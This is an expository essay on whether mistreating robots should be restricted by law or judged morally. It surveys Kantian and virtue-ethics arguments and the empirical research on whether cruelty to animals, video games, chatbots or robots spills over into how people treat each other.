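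Public feeling may predict which laws people will ask for, but protecting horses and not cows because people are fonder of horses looks more like an inconsistency than a principle to extend to robots. Darling acknowledged that some people would object to basing laws on sentiment. The Kantian argument is more promising because it would apply even to robots that nobody is fond of.

### Flattery's premises

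Flattery has given the argument its most careful statement. His version for animals runs roughly as follows:

1. People who regularly treat animals badly become more likely to treat human beings badly.
2. Everyone has a duty to avoid conduct that raises their risk of mistreating other people.
3. So we ought to avoid treating animals badly.

His version for robots concerns "sentient-like" ones, which look and behave like beings that can feel:

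1. People who regularly treat sentient-like robots badly become more likely to treat human beings badly.
2. Everyone has a duty to avoid conduct that raises their risk of mistreating other people.
3. So we ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

Treating a robot "badly" means treating it in a way that would be wrong if it had moral status, so the term does not assume that it has any. The claim that people who do this become more likely to treat other people badly is about most people, and a few exceptions would not refute it. Flattery assumes a duty to avoid such risks but allows that stronger reasons can override it. The argument then depends on whether mistreating robots changes how people treat each other, and he knows of no study showing that it does. The argument uses only Kant's prediction and leaves out the duty to oneself.

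To justify a law, the argument also needs a reason for society to intervene. Flattery thinks society has reason to prohibit, or at least strongly discourage, behaviour that makes people more likely to wrong one another.

### Two people who kick a robot dog

An engineer might regularly kick a robot dog at work to test its balance, and a man might kick one in his garden every evening for fun. A robot that staggers and scrambles as Spot does is plainly sentient-like, and both people treat it badly in Flattery's sense, since it would be wrong to kick a real dog for either reason. If regularly treating such robots badly makes people worse towards other people, the argument counts against both of them.

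The engineer's test, however, may prevent a heavy robot from falling on somebody later, whereas the man in the garden has only his amusement to weigh against the risk to himself. The engineer could also reduce his own risk by having a machine deliver the push.

The argument may still seem to judge the wrong person more harshly, because the engineer may have more sympathy to lose. Flattery partly answers this objection. He grants that some people who abuse both animals and human beings do so because they already lack empathy, but he thinks that continued abuse probably entrenches the lack. He thinks the same worry applies to robots, so on his view the evening kicks would make an unsympathetic man even less sympathetic.

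Kant's duty to oneself more easily distinguishes an engineer who kicks a robot to test it from a man who kicks it for pleasure. Kant objected to wanton destruction, and the engineer's kicks are not wanton. He allowed experiments on animals but condemned painful ones that served no serious purpose. If the engineer kicks the robot only because the test is necessary, he seems not to violate his duty to himself, whereas the man who does it for pleasure may well violate his.

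### What the law protects now

Existing law would treat the man and the engineer alike if the man kicked his own robot and the engineer had permission to kick his employer's. Vandalism laws protect a robot from strangers, which is why hitchBOT's creators could have pressed charges, but not from its owner. Flattery compares the robot to a car, because people may smash the windows of their own car but not a neighbour's. A law that followed from his argument would also apply to owners.

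There seems to be no such law yet, so robots have legal protection only as property. Saudi Arabia made Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics, a citizen in 2017. Sophia would presumably have the same rights as other Saudi citizens if the country took this seriously, but the announcement looks more like publicity than law. The Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of voluntary principles, opposes technology that encourages cruelty to robots that look and act like people or animals.

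Lawmakers who wanted to go further would have a precedent, as DRZE notes that early animal protection laws were based on the belief that cruelty to animals brutalises people. According to Flattery, such laws are now usually based on animals being sentient. Lawmakers could not give that reason for protecting robots unless they accepted something like the welfare explanation.

### "Animals are sentient beings and robots are not"

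In *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio accept that people become attached to both robots and animals. But they think the comparison is misleading, because "Animals are sentient beings and robots are not." John Danaher, in *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), objects that they assert this difference more than they argue for it, since he thinks only a robot's behaviour could settle whether it is sentient.

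The Kantian argument does not depend on Danaher's, because it applies even if robots feel nothing. Flattery replies that Kant's reason for sparing the dog was to protect people's habits of response to one another, not to prevent the dog's suffering. A dog's yelp engages the same habits as a human cry, and kicking the dog weakens them. A robot's yelp may engage them too, whether or not the robot feels pain.

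Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, makes a better objection based on people's beliefs. We believe that a dog yelps because it is in pain and that a robot does not. Someone who gets used to kicking robots may therefore be getting used only to kicking things they think feel nothing, in which case they need not become any readier to kick a dog or a child.

Flattery answers that people's moral reactions depend much more on the behaviour they see than on such beliefs, and cites Spot, hitchBOT, the Geneva workshop and the Hexbug experiment. Viewers who thought a mistreated Atlas could hardly feel pain still wanted more compassion for it, which supports him. But he says the Hexbug experiment showed more empathy for a toy with a mental life, when people hesitated at least as long with the nameless toy, and the refusals in Geneva may have been largely due to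 the audience.

Even perfect evidence of this kind would show only that people react to robots they believe feel nothing. It would not show that people who keep ignoring the reaction lose it, or that they then react less to human beings. Surgeons get used to cutting into flesh without becoming more willing to stab anyone. Flattery could reply that surgery helps the patient, and that surgeons don't learn to ignore cries of pain. Only evidence could show whether people can likewise get used to kicking robots without becoming more willing to hurt anyone.

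Johnson and Verdicchio also have doubts about the evidence on animals, since many farmers and abattoir workers are not violent towards people. Danaher agrees that the comparison with animals is unnecessary, because the effects of cruelty to robots need their own evidence. Johnson and Verdicchio add that, even if such cruelty did harden people, the law would not have to give robots rights. It could instead restrict what people do to humanoid robots or how companies design them.

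Part of this disagreement is about the word "rights." Flattery uses it for any protection that a society gives a being through its laws or norms, so he would count a rule against kicking humanoid robots as a robot right. Johnson and Verdicchio evidently would not. Still, their suggestion about design is a real alternative for robots, though not for animals, because a company can build a robot that shows no signs of suffering.

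### Robots as fictional characters

Sweeney thinks fiction is a better comparison than animals. On her account, which she calls fictional dualism, a social robot is a mechanical object to which people add an imaginary character. Someone who pities a Roomba stuck under the sofa has imagined a Roomba with wishes and feels sorry that it can't fulfil them. People cry at a film and laugh about it minutes later, and they don't make important decisions out of sympathy for its characters. A person who kicks a robot cannot hurt the object, which feels nothing, or the character, who doesn't exist.

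Sweeney then considers how the kicking might still harm other people. David Levy, who has written about robot ethics, worries that children who see their parents hit or shout at a robot will think it acceptable to treat people that way. Sweeney replies that children also see their parents hit a laptop when it crashes, and nobody expects them to conclude this. The reply works less well for a robot that cries out, since Levy's worry is about children who see the robot as something like a person.

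She also asks whether people could use robots to practise violence. She argues that a student who has only fought a self-defence robot would find a human opponent very different, with warm skin and sweat. Even if engineers made the robot feel exactly like a person, the student would still know that only the human opponent could be in pain. She thinks we have more to fear from someone who kills an insect without a thought than from someone who needlessly damages a robot.

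Sweeney doesn't think the distress of onlookers justifies a ban either. Broadcasters show boxing to huge audiences that include children, so banning robot abuse because it upsets people would seem to require banning boxing too. She follows John Stuart Mill in holding that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, but she accepts that the law reasonably forbids some behaviour that harms nobody directly, such as public indecency.

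This leaves room for a law against abusing robots in public. Flattery mentions the writer Mamak, who is concerned about public violence towards robots because it makes people uncomfortable, but who thinks the law should not ban it in private. Such a law would protect the neighbour's feelings, but the man who kicks his robot dog every evening could carry on out of sight, so the law would do nothing about his character.

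For children, Sweeney prefers disapproval to legislation. A mother who taught her child to destroy teddy bears in sacrificial ceremonies would be a bad parent but not a criminal. Sweeney also fears that laws protecting robots would hold back useful ones such as Paro, which can comfort dementia patients when a live animal would be unsuitable. A rule against torturing Paro would not obviously have that effect, though a broader law might.

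Coghlan and colleagues doubt that robots are only like fictional characters. They imagine a robot that struggles when attacked, tries to get away and asks other people for help. Unlike someone watching a film, a passer-by would have to decide what to do, and even walking on would be a decision. They think that kindness or cruelty to such robots could encourage the same behaviour towards people and animals, even if everyone knows that the robots feel nothing. They are most worried about young children, whose characters are still forming, and about animals, which have little legal protection.

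In *Vet Ethics*, a column for vets, Coghlan conjectures that robot animals may become realistic enough to fool people subconsciously, a mechanism that could support Darling's argument. But Coghlan and colleagues do not go as far as Darling on legislation. They want society to monitor how robots influence people, and think that laws against cruelty to robots are "perhaps" excessive in a liberal society.

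### Coeckelbergh's "Kantian dog"

Mark Coeckelbergh, who thinks that moral status comes from relationships, has both criticized and used indirect arguments. According to Flattery, Coeckelbergh complained that they justify protecting robots entirely by our own good, when at least part of the reason should lie in the robot. Flattery replies that this complaint rejects the argument's starting point without finding a fault in its reasoning. If robots feel nothing and only beings that feel have moral status, robots have no good of their own to consider.

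Coeckelbergh later worked out an indirect approach himself. He treats the robot as a "Kantian dog", meaning something that people believe has no moral standing of its own, or whose standing they know nothing about. He then proposes four conditions, any of which is enough for people to give a robot some indirect standing:

- Other people would regard anyone who mistreated it as a bad person, or as a danger to human beings.
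- Somebody is attached to it.
- Somebody needs it as a partner in work or play, as a blind person needs a guide dog.
- People seriously doubt whether it has moral standing, in which case they should be cautious, since people in Kant's time were too confident about dogs.

The condition about attachment explains why it would be wrong to smash a patient's Paro, and the one about work might protect a delivery robot whose customer is waiting for dinner. Protection for a robot that nobody likes or needs would depend mainly on what onlookers think of the person who mistreats it. The condition about onlookers may be circular, because if they think badly of the man in the garden because they believe that kicking his robot is wrong, their opinion can't be what makes it wrong. Coeckelbergh accepts that indirect standing depends on how people see one another, but denies that this makes every way of treating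 robots acceptable, because people learn from experience which ways of living are good for them.

His appeal to doubt is a different kind of reason, because someone who spares a robot in case it can suffer is concerned about the robot. This is a cautious form of the welfare explanation, and it does not apply to people who are sure that the robot feels nothing.

### Building fewer robots that seem to feel

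Even if all of Flattery's replies succeed, and mistreating sentient-like robots does make people treat each other worse, it does not follow that the law should protect the robots. Drinking and stressful jobs such as policing may also make people treat others badly, and few people would ban them for that reason. Flattery answers that a law could focus on the most worrying cases, robots that look and act very much like human beings or animals.

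He is more concerned that the law would protect people by protecting the machines that had created the risk. Kant was writing about animals that already exist, but people can choose not to build robots that whimper. Having fewer such robots would reduce the risk more effectively than telling people how to treat them, and it would avoid a divisive change in the law. Flattery concludes that supporters of the argument should, other things being equal, prefer to "Minimize Sentient Appearance" in robots that people will interact with.

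This requires more than honesty from designers. Margaret Boden and her colleagues had proposed that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, so that companies do not exploit vulnerable people. A robot dog with a clear panel over its circuits could meet their standard but not Flattery's, because someone looking straight at the circuits might still wince when the dog yelped. Flattery is concerned with robots that make people react whether they want to or not. He does not object to every machine that people might become fond of, since many people kept rocks as pets in the 1970s.

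He also allows exceptions. A robot that seems to have feelings might provide health care that other robots could not, or even help some people become kinder. The benefits could then outweigh the risk, and designers would have to judge each use separately.

Applying the principle to Pleo would mean removing its whimper, and with it much of the toy's appeal. The principle is harder to apply to Spot. Boston Dynamics could make the robot look less like a dog, but the stagger and scrambling legs that upset viewers also keep it upright when someone pushes it.

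## Does cruelty to robots make people crueller to others?

Flattery's argument and the viewer's fear of "a slippery slope" are right only if abusing robots makes people treat other people or animals worse than they otherwise would. This is hard to test. Even if robot abusers are crueller than other people and abused robots before they hurt anyone, they might have hurt the same people if robots had never existed.

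### A town where robot abuse changes nobody

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are callous. Half of the callous people and 5% of the other 800 have abused a robot. Each year, 30% of the callous people and 5% of the others hit somebody, and having abused a robot makes no difference to either rate.

| Invented figures | Abused a robot | Of these, hit somebody | Never abused a robot | Of these, hit somebody |
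|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callous people | 100 | 30 (30%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Other people | 40 | 2 (5%) | 760 | 38 (5%) |
| Whole town | 140 | 32 (23%) | 860 | 68 (8%) |

Robot abusers in this town are almost three times as likely as other people to hit somebody. But callousness causes both behaviours, and if the town got rid of its robots, the same 100 people would still hit somebody. Watching the town for years might not reveal this, because a callous boy may kick a robot at 15 and hit his girlfriend at 20 without the first act causing the second.

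Researchers can get around this problem in two ways. They can measure how aggressive people are at the start and compare those with similar levels, although this depends on how good the measurement is. Or they can randomly assign people to abuse something or leave it alone, so that both groups contain similar numbers of callous people. That experiment would be unethical with dogs. It would be easy to justify with robots unless the cruel habits argument is right, because the experiment would then make its participants crueller.

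### People who are cruel to animals

Kant's prediction was about cruelty to animals, and research on that is much older than research on robots. According to *Was Jack the Ripper a Slaughterman?*, John Macdonald in 1961 became the first to study whether childhood cruelty to animals leads to violence against people. He examined 100 patients and found that the most sadistic had wet the bed, set fires and been cruel to animals as children. He concluded that the combination could be a strong predictor of homicidal behaviour. Criminologists use the term "violence graduation" for the idea that people start by hurting animals and move on to humans. Macdonald later compared violent psychiatric patients with non-violent ones, and could not confirm that the violent ones were more likely to have abused animals.

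Cruelty to animals and violence at home often occur together. *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* reports that 53% of abused women in one comparison described cruelty to pets, against 13% of women who had not been abused. Among men arrested for domestic violence, 41% said they had been cruel to animals as adults, compared with 1.5% of the general population. A shared cause could produce even gaps this large, as it does in the invented town. Some of the cruelty is also part of the violence rather than a step towards it. *Integrating animal cruelty exposure into person-centered models of childhood adversity* (2025) describes people who hurt or threaten a pet to frighten and control their partner, which is already abuse.

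If practising on animals teaches violence in particular, as the violence graduation hypothesis holds, cruelty to animals should predict assault better than theft. Where researchers measured both violent and non-violent crime, however, animal cruelty predicted them equally well. This was so even though pooled results from 14 studies showed that violent prisoners and patients were more likely than non-violent ones to have a history of animal cruelty. *The animal cruelty-delinquency relationship* (Walters, 2024) compares violence graduation with rival explanations, including "deviance generalization", the view that people who break one kind of rule tend to break others and that cruelty to animals is one sign of this tendency. Deviance generalization implies that animal cruelty should predict both kinds of crime equally well. This doesn't rule out that cruelty to animals makes some people worse,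 but most of the correlation can be explained without supposing that it does.

Slaughterhouses come closer to testing Kant's idea, because most people presumably work there for the wages, not because they enjoy killing. *Was Jack the Ripper a Slaughterman?* reports that violent crime rises around slaughterhouses, and researchers attribute most of the increase to domestic violence and child abuse. In 2009, Fitzgerald and colleagues interpreted this kind of evidence as violence spilling over from the work onto people with less power, such as women and children. If they are right, repeated killing can harden people who were not especially cruel to begin with. But the figures describe places, so we can't tell from them whether the people who hit their children were the ones who killed the animals. Unpleasant and dangerous work might also strain a family even when it doesn't involve animals.

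### Players of violent video games

Video games are a closer parallel to robots than animals are, since the victims feel nothing and the player knows it. Sparrow describes two camps that scorn each other. Many social psychologists and some feminists think it obvious that enjoying violent or sexist media makes people behave worse. Many scholars of games and culture think there is little or no evidence for this, and stress that there is no visible effect on national rates of violent crime. The two sides' estimates from studies that followed young people over time are closer than their dispute suggests.

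Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time*, pooled 24 studies with more than 17,000 participants, which measured aggression at the start and again three months to four years later. Young people who played more violent games became slightly more aggressive than others who had started out equally aggressive. When the researchers also adjusted for other differences, someone whose violent play was one standard deviation above average ended up about 0.08 standard deviations more physically aggressive.

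By contrast, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?*, pooled 28 samples totalling about 21,000 young people. They found a correlation of 0.06 between aggressive game play and later aggression, which accounts for less than half of one per cent of the differences in aggression. In the studies that followed the most good research practices, the correlation was 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that weak methods and researchers' expectations explain the link better than any real effect.

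Two later studies left less room for such problems. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, preregistered their study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before they saw the data. They asked about 1,000 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 which games they played, used official ratings to measure how violent each game was, and asked carers to report on the teenagers' aggression. They found no link between violent games and aggression. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2019), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, randomly assigned adults to play *Grand Theft Auto V* every day for two months, to play the peaceful game *The Sims 3*, or to play nothing. They found no increase in aggression from the violent game, but the study had only 77 participants, and groups of about 25 can reliably reveal only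 large effects.

If robots affect people as violent video games do, abusing robots might make people a little more aggressive or make no difference. A small effect could still matter if millions of people mistreated their robots, but nobody would notice it among their own acquaintances.

### After talking to a machine

No study appears to have tracked, over months or years, whether people who abuse robots go on to treat people or animals worse. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, found little evidence that people carry toxic behaviour towards voice assistants into real life, and called for long-term research on people who abuse them. The existing experiments are short and use chatbots or simple game-playing programs.

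The study that comes closest to testing abuse is *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026). People with supervisory jobs asked ChatGPT for a public statement about a toy that had made children ill, and then for advice on whether the company should warn its customers. The researchers told one group to praise the chatbot and say it should feel proud, another to blame it and say it should feel ashamed, a third to express anger, and a fourth to stay neutral. All the participants then wrote to an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had confessed to forgetting a critical product test.

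Across the 151 emails analysed, people who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion than people who had praised it (averages of 2.21 and 1.38, a gap of roughly 0.7 standard deviations), and their tone was more hostile and disappointed. This is a large effect for a few minutes' typing, but Bernays and colleagues report no clear difference between the blaming and neutral groups, so praise may have made people kinder and blame may have done nothing. The participants had also been following instructions. Someone who has just spent several minutes telling a chatbot to be ashamed has harsh words fresh in mind when Jamie owns up, and may suspect that the researchers want harshness. To count as a habit, the harshness would have to last beyond the session.

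Working with a machine can make people judge others more harshly afterwards, even if they haven't abused it. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which people had two and a half minutes to write a funny caption for a photograph with a partner. Some believed the partner was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex, but it was always GPT-4. People were more demanding towards the supposed AI, though not clearly less polite. Afterwards, those who thought they had worked with an AI rated a caption by someone else, "Taylor", between 0.21 and 0.24 standard deviations lower than those who thought they had worked with Alex.

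Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, found something similar with 4,171 people who played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to exploit the other. Participants played ten rounds with a program, which the researchers described to some as a bot and to others as a person, and then ten rounds with a real person. Those who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the real person. Their odds of cooperating were about half those of the other group in the first experiment and about three quarters in the second. For somebody who would otherwise cooperate half the time, the second figure means cooperating about 43% of the time.

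The second figure is more trustworthy because, in the first experiment, people who had played a bot were more likely to suspect that the next player was also a bot. Neither experiment by Harrell and Traeger had a group that skipped the first game, and Tey and colleagues had no group that wrote a caption alone. It is therefore unclear whether the bots made people colder or the supposed human partners made them warmer.

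Harrell and Traeger's result also fits the cruel habits argument less well than it seems to. In that argument, people's own conduct towards the machine changes them. But the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for how cooperative each participant had been in the first game. Part of it came from participants' lower empathy for a bot, which they reported before the game started. The program's conduct also mattered. People whose partner had copied their own last move became more cooperative with the next person, and people whose partner had never cooperated became less so, about as much whether they thought the partner was a bot or a person.

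### Children and voice assistants

Parents worry that children who bark orders at a voice assistant will start speaking to people the same way. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, tested whether children would use with people a habit of speech that they could only have learned from a machine. An animated character on a tablet, controlled by a hidden researcher, told 22 children aged five to ten that they could say "bungo" whenever it talked too slowly. Later their parents and an unfamiliar researcher each spoke slowly on purpose. In the laboratory, 68% of the children said "bungo" to their parent, and 55% did so at home, but only 18% said it to the unfamiliar researcher.

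Children readily used the word outside their conversations with the machine, but they were selective. They used it as a joke with their parents and mostly kept to ordinary manners with a stranger. Some objected when their parents copied the machine, and Hiniker told the University of Washington (2021) that children have "a very deep sense" that robots are not people. She also told GeekWire that it was "too simple" to assume that everything children learn from a device will carry over to people.

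Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, draw a stronger conclusion from the evidence. They cite the "bungo" experiment to support the view that people come to talk to one another as they talk to machines. They also cite Garg and Sengupta, who followed 18 families with a voice assistant for an average of 58 weeks. One parent in that study said that when they didn't listen to their son, he would "just start shouting in an aggressive tone", because Google responded to it. This is the best evidence of a bad habit spreading from a machine at home, but small children also shout at their parents in homes without a voice assistant, and the study had no such homes for comparison.

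Ordering digital assistants about does not seem to make adults ruder. In *Thank You, Siri*, Burton and Gaskin (2019) surveyed and observed 274 people to compare their general politeness with their politeness to digital assistants. They had expected a connection, but Gaskin told his university, BYU, that they had found "little reason to worry" about such an effect.

### People who already abuse machines

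Surveys find that people who mistreat other people also tend to mistreat machines. Pál, Zsido and Basler (2026), in *If it doesn't have a soul, it doesn't hurt?*, asked 289 people, mostly young women, how often they had bullied others or been bullied, and how often they had insulted, teased or threatened a chatbot. On a scale of chatbot abuse from 6 (never) to 30 (always), people with little experience of bullying or being bullied averaged 7.0, bullies averaged 11.6, and people who were both bullies and victims averaged 14.9.

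Those two groups contained only 11 and 25 people, and everyone reported on themselves at a single point in time. The invented town would show the same pattern. An earlier study by Strait and colleagues, which Lima and Morisseau describe, found that people who were abusive towards robots online were also more abusive in their other tweets. Strait's team put this down to some people being more antisocial than others. Pál and colleagues suspect a causal effect as well, but acknowledge that their data can't show one.

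*The AI Double Standard* (2024) mentions a finding by Chernyak and Gary that children with a pet dog treat robot dogs better than other children do. Living with a dog may teach children to be gentle with anything that resembles a dog, or gentler families may be more likely to keep dogs.

### Robots as a harmless outlet

Some people hope for the opposite effect, that a man who takes out his anger on a robot will be less angry with his family. Guingrich and Graziano call this effect "relief" and the forming of cruel habits "practice". *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* describes "cathartic objects" by the designer Luria, including a cushion that vibrates when someone sticks a sharp tool into it and shakes harder with each tool until they all fall out. Luria also proposed a humanlike bust that would react as if in pain when people threw knives at it, on the theory that a target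 that reacts gives more relief than a silent pillow.

A robot could work as an outlet only if attacking it lowered a person's anger for long enough to spare somebody, and if it replaced a living victim instead of adding another target. Pál and colleagues report that research has consistently failed to support the idea that venting reduces aggression, and that attacking even a symbolic target tends to increase it. These findings count against the outlet argument and give some support to the cruel habits argument, because a symbolic target, like a robot, can't suffer. But people may lash out more readily just after venting without becoming more aggressive in the long run.

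Abusing a robot could still work as an outlet simply by taking up time. A man kicking a robot is not kicking his dog at that moment, but this helps only if he would otherwise have kicked the dog, and he might kick both.

Sparrow points out that anyone who expects mistreating robots to provide an outlet for cruel urges must also accept that how people treat robots affects how they behave elsewhere. So must anyone who hopes that looking after a robot pet will teach a child to look after a real one. A person who is sure that fantasy never affects behaviour has to reject the outlet argument as well as the slippery slope argument. Sparrow doubts that fantasy has no influence at all, since companies would hardly spend so much on advertising if it had none.

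### Would a robot's body make a difference?

The results on games may not apply to robots. A player attacks a dog in a game by pressing a button, but kicking a robot dog takes the same movement as kicking a real one. If habits are partly physical, mistreating robots is better practice for cruelty than attacking characters in games. In *Robots are already with us*, a BBC Science Focus column, one of the researchers on the Hexbug experiment says that people behave differently towards robots with bodies than towards characters on a screen, partly because of an inborn response to physical movement. The younger children in Shen's study likewise objected more often on Momo's behalf when Momo had a body.

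A robot that reacts to being hit could encourage cruelty or discourage it. Its stagger or cry might prompt sympathy that the kicker learns to suppress, as Flattery fears. People might also enjoy the reaction, as some of the children who attacked the robot in the Japanese mall did. Or the reaction might stop them, as the robot's pitiful sounds did in Wieringa's shaking experiment. Willing (2025), in *Customer Reactions to Robot Mistreatment Could Redefine Service Culture*, describes Taeshik Gong's research on onlookers. Customers who saw somebody mistreat a service robot either came to see such behaviour as normal or felt empathy. Times Higher Education's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* adds that humanlike features made empathy more likely.

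These findings concern people's immediate reactions to a robot. Nobody seems to have tested whether abusing a physical robot carries over to people more than abusing a video game character does, and the chatbots in the experiments above had no bodies. A proper test could borrow the design of the *Grand Theft Auto* experiment. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four daily tasks for two months: kicking a robot dog that staggers, kicking one that doesn't react, kicking a dog in a video game, or taking the robot for a walk. Some weeks later, in what looked like a separate study, the participants would have to deal with an irritating stranger or a disobedient puppy.

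If the effect were about 0.2 standard deviations, the size Tey and colleagues found for harsher marks, the experiment would need roughly 400 people in each group, or 1,600 in total. Few laboratories could recruit that many people for two months or afford the robots.

### Why people might believe it anyway

The public may be convinced that cruelty to robots spreads to people whether or not it does. Parents were concerned about voice assistants without waiting for evidence, and according to BBC Science Focus, Amazon and Google responded with optional features that encourage children to say "please" and "thank you". Everyday experience would also seem to confirm the belief even if it were false. In the invented town, anyone who knew a few robot abusers would notice that they were more violent than other people, but could not tell that abusing robots hadn't caused the violence.

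Yang and colleagues quoted viewers who feared a slippery slope but did not count them, so the number of people who object to robot abuse for this reason is unknown. An experimenter could test how much this fear matters by changing the belief behind it, as De Freitas and colleagues changed people's views on robot consciousness with a video. Half of the participants would hear a psychologist say that abusing robots does not make people crueller to others, and the other half would hear an unrelated talk. Everyone would then watch a man kick his own robot. If fear for future victims drives the disapproval, the first group should mind the kicking much less.

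## Cruelty to a robot as a sign of bad character

The evidence on whether abusing robots makes people crueller is thin and disputed, but some people think the abuse is wrong either way. Yang and colleagues quote one viewer who argued that bullying something that "cannot fight back is a moral failing". The philosopher Robert Sparrow defends a similar view. He thinks the argument that abusing robots builds cruel habits will only persuade people who already believe that fantasy affects behaviour, so he looks for a reason that cruelty to robots is wrong regardless of its effects.

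He finds it in virtue ethics, a tradition that draws largely on Aristotle. Virtue ethicists hold that the best way to live ethically is to develop good character traits, such as kindness and courage, and to get rid of bad ones, such as cruelty. Other theories mostly start by asking which actions are right, whereas a virtue ethicist first asks what sort of person would do such a thing. Character includes feelings and fantasies as well as behaviour. Kind people, for example, are happy to learn of other people's kindness, and want to help even when they can't.

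Sparrow argues that "only a cruel person would take pleasure in" torturing a robot. The pleasure is part of what cruelty is, so the act is vicious even if the person never harms a living thing. Sparrow's argument is about what makes robot abuse wrong, while the character explanation is about why people object to it. Showing that his argument is sound or unsound would not show whether people object for his reason.

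### A dog, two butlers and a replica

Sparrow supports his view with three imaginary cases. In the first, a man owns a robot dog that looks much more like a real dog than Spot does, and can flinch, cower and cry out in pain. He beats it with growing rage and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. He bought the robot for this purpose, so nobody can condemn him for damaging someone else's property.

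People who condemn him may still have several reasons. The robot's cries would trigger automatic sympathy, and anyone who saw a man in such a rage might fear for his family. He also doesn't clearly fit Sparrow's formula, because he is furious and may not be enjoying himself. When people hit a printer in a temper, we usually blame poor self-control, not cruelty.

In the second case, a man owns a black robot butler and a white one. He is polite and considerate to the white robot, but he orders the black one about, swears at it and sometimes beats it viciously. Sparrow suspects that many people will call this racist and wrong. Of the three cases, this one gives the character explanation the clearest support. People who half believed that robots suffer would object to the beatings whatever the robot's colour, so sympathy for the robot doesn't explain the charge of racism. The charge is about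 the man's attitude to black people, and it seems fair even if he takes no pleasure in the beatings and swears out of habit. He would seem just as racist if he lived alone on an island and never met anyone again, so the charge doesn't depend on the idea that he is practising for how he will treat black people.

In the third case, your former partner builds a realistic robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Sparrow thinks this would be wrong even if you never found out. He considers the objection that the act is wrong because it would upset you, and replies that it is unclear why you should be so upset unless it was already wrong in some way. In a milder version for Monash Lens, the former partner laughs with glee while beating the replica with a baseball bat.

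The robots in the second and third cases stand for people, as a doll or a photograph could. When a crowd burns an effigy of a politician, everyone understands that the crowd hates the politician. Sparrow told Monash University that ethical questions about robots are ultimately questions about people's relations with one another. We can therefore learn less from these two cases about Spot, which resembles a dog but doesn't stand for anybody, and even less about a delivery robot.

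Sparrow seems to accept that it matters what a robot represents. SMBtech's *Monash Researcher Warns Ethical Frameworks For Legged Robots Are Not Keeping Pace* (August 2026) quoted him as saying that kicking a robot vacuum cleaner "might just express frustration", but kicking a robot dog reveals something "far more troubling" about a person's character.

Yet he was lenient towards a young woman in Brisbane who kicked a robot dog called Stampy. Writing in Monash Lens, he called her impulse "quintessentially human", and suggested that some hostility towards robots may be healthy in a democracy when the authorities use them to spy on people. If she saw Stampy as a surveillance machine, her kick is weak evidence of how she feels about dogs. To judge someone for kicking a robot, an observer would need to know what that person thinks it is, as well as what it looks like.

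### Why kindness might not count

Sparrow holds that cruelty to a robot shows bad character, but he denies that kindness to one shows good character. He imagines someone who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for "walks", gives it "treats" and speaks to it in a kind voice, and he finds nothing in this to admire. He admits that the difference is puzzling and offers two arguments for it.

The first compares failed attempts at good and bad actions. We judge attempted murder almost as harshly as murder, even if the attempt was hopelessly incompetent, because it shows the same motive. We give less credit to people who bungle an attempt to help, since someone who really cared would have tried harder to find out what works. Cruelty and kindness to a robot both fail, because the robot feels nothing. The cruelty still shows a cruel disposition, but the failure of the kindness makes us doubt that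 it was real.

Sparrow thinks this explains why we praise kindness to robots less than we condemn cruelty to them, but not why we shouldn't praise it at all. For that he relies on practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the ability to see what a good life involves and how to act on that in a given situation. Aristotle held that nobody can have any virtue without it, and it requires some knowledge of how the world works. Kindness aims at the welfare of people and other creatures that can feel. A practically wise person knows that a robot has no welfare, so someone who is "kind" to one lacks the wisdom that real kindness needs. Vices such as cruelty don't require practical wisdom.

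Sparrow allows two exceptions. The first is for people who wince when somebody kicks a robot dog, since they may be showing concern for dogs, which is evidence of a kind disposition. By this standard, the pity some viewers felt for Spot reflects well on them. The second is for people who reasonably mistake a robot for a living thing, like someone who wades into a river to save what looks like a drowning spaniel. Sparrow thinks we are a long way from robots that could fool people for more than a moment in ordinary circumstances.

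The comparison with attempted murder has a weakness. A poisoner whose poison fails believed it would work, but someone who kicks a robot, sure that it feels nothing, isn't trying to cause pain. He is more like an actor who stabs a colleague with a retractable knife. Sparrow therefore has to claim that enjoying even a pretence of suffering is vicious. He accepts this, and concludes that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is itself unethical. He must then also criticise a video game player who enjoys running over pedestrians. Anyone who thinks the player is harmless needs a further reason to think the man who kicks a robot is worse.

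Miyahara and Shimizu, in *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, also appeal to practical wisdom to argue against kindness to machines, in their case chatbots. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine argued that the company should respect the wishes of LaMDA, a language model that had generated claims to be a person with feelings. A compassionate person listens to requests for better treatment, but Miyahara and Shimizu think Lemoine took compassion too far. LaMDA had produced these claims in answer to leading questions. Another model, GPT-3, answered that it was very exciting to be a squirrel when someone asked what that was like. Sparrow calls kindness to robots morally neutral at best, whereas Miyahara and Shimizu regard indiscriminate sincerity towards chatbots as a sign of moral immaturity.

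### Coeckelbergh's reply

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, thinks that virtue and vice should be treated alike. He argues that even if people are quicker to condemn than to praise, this may be a mistake, and perhaps they should praise kindness more, including kindness to robots.

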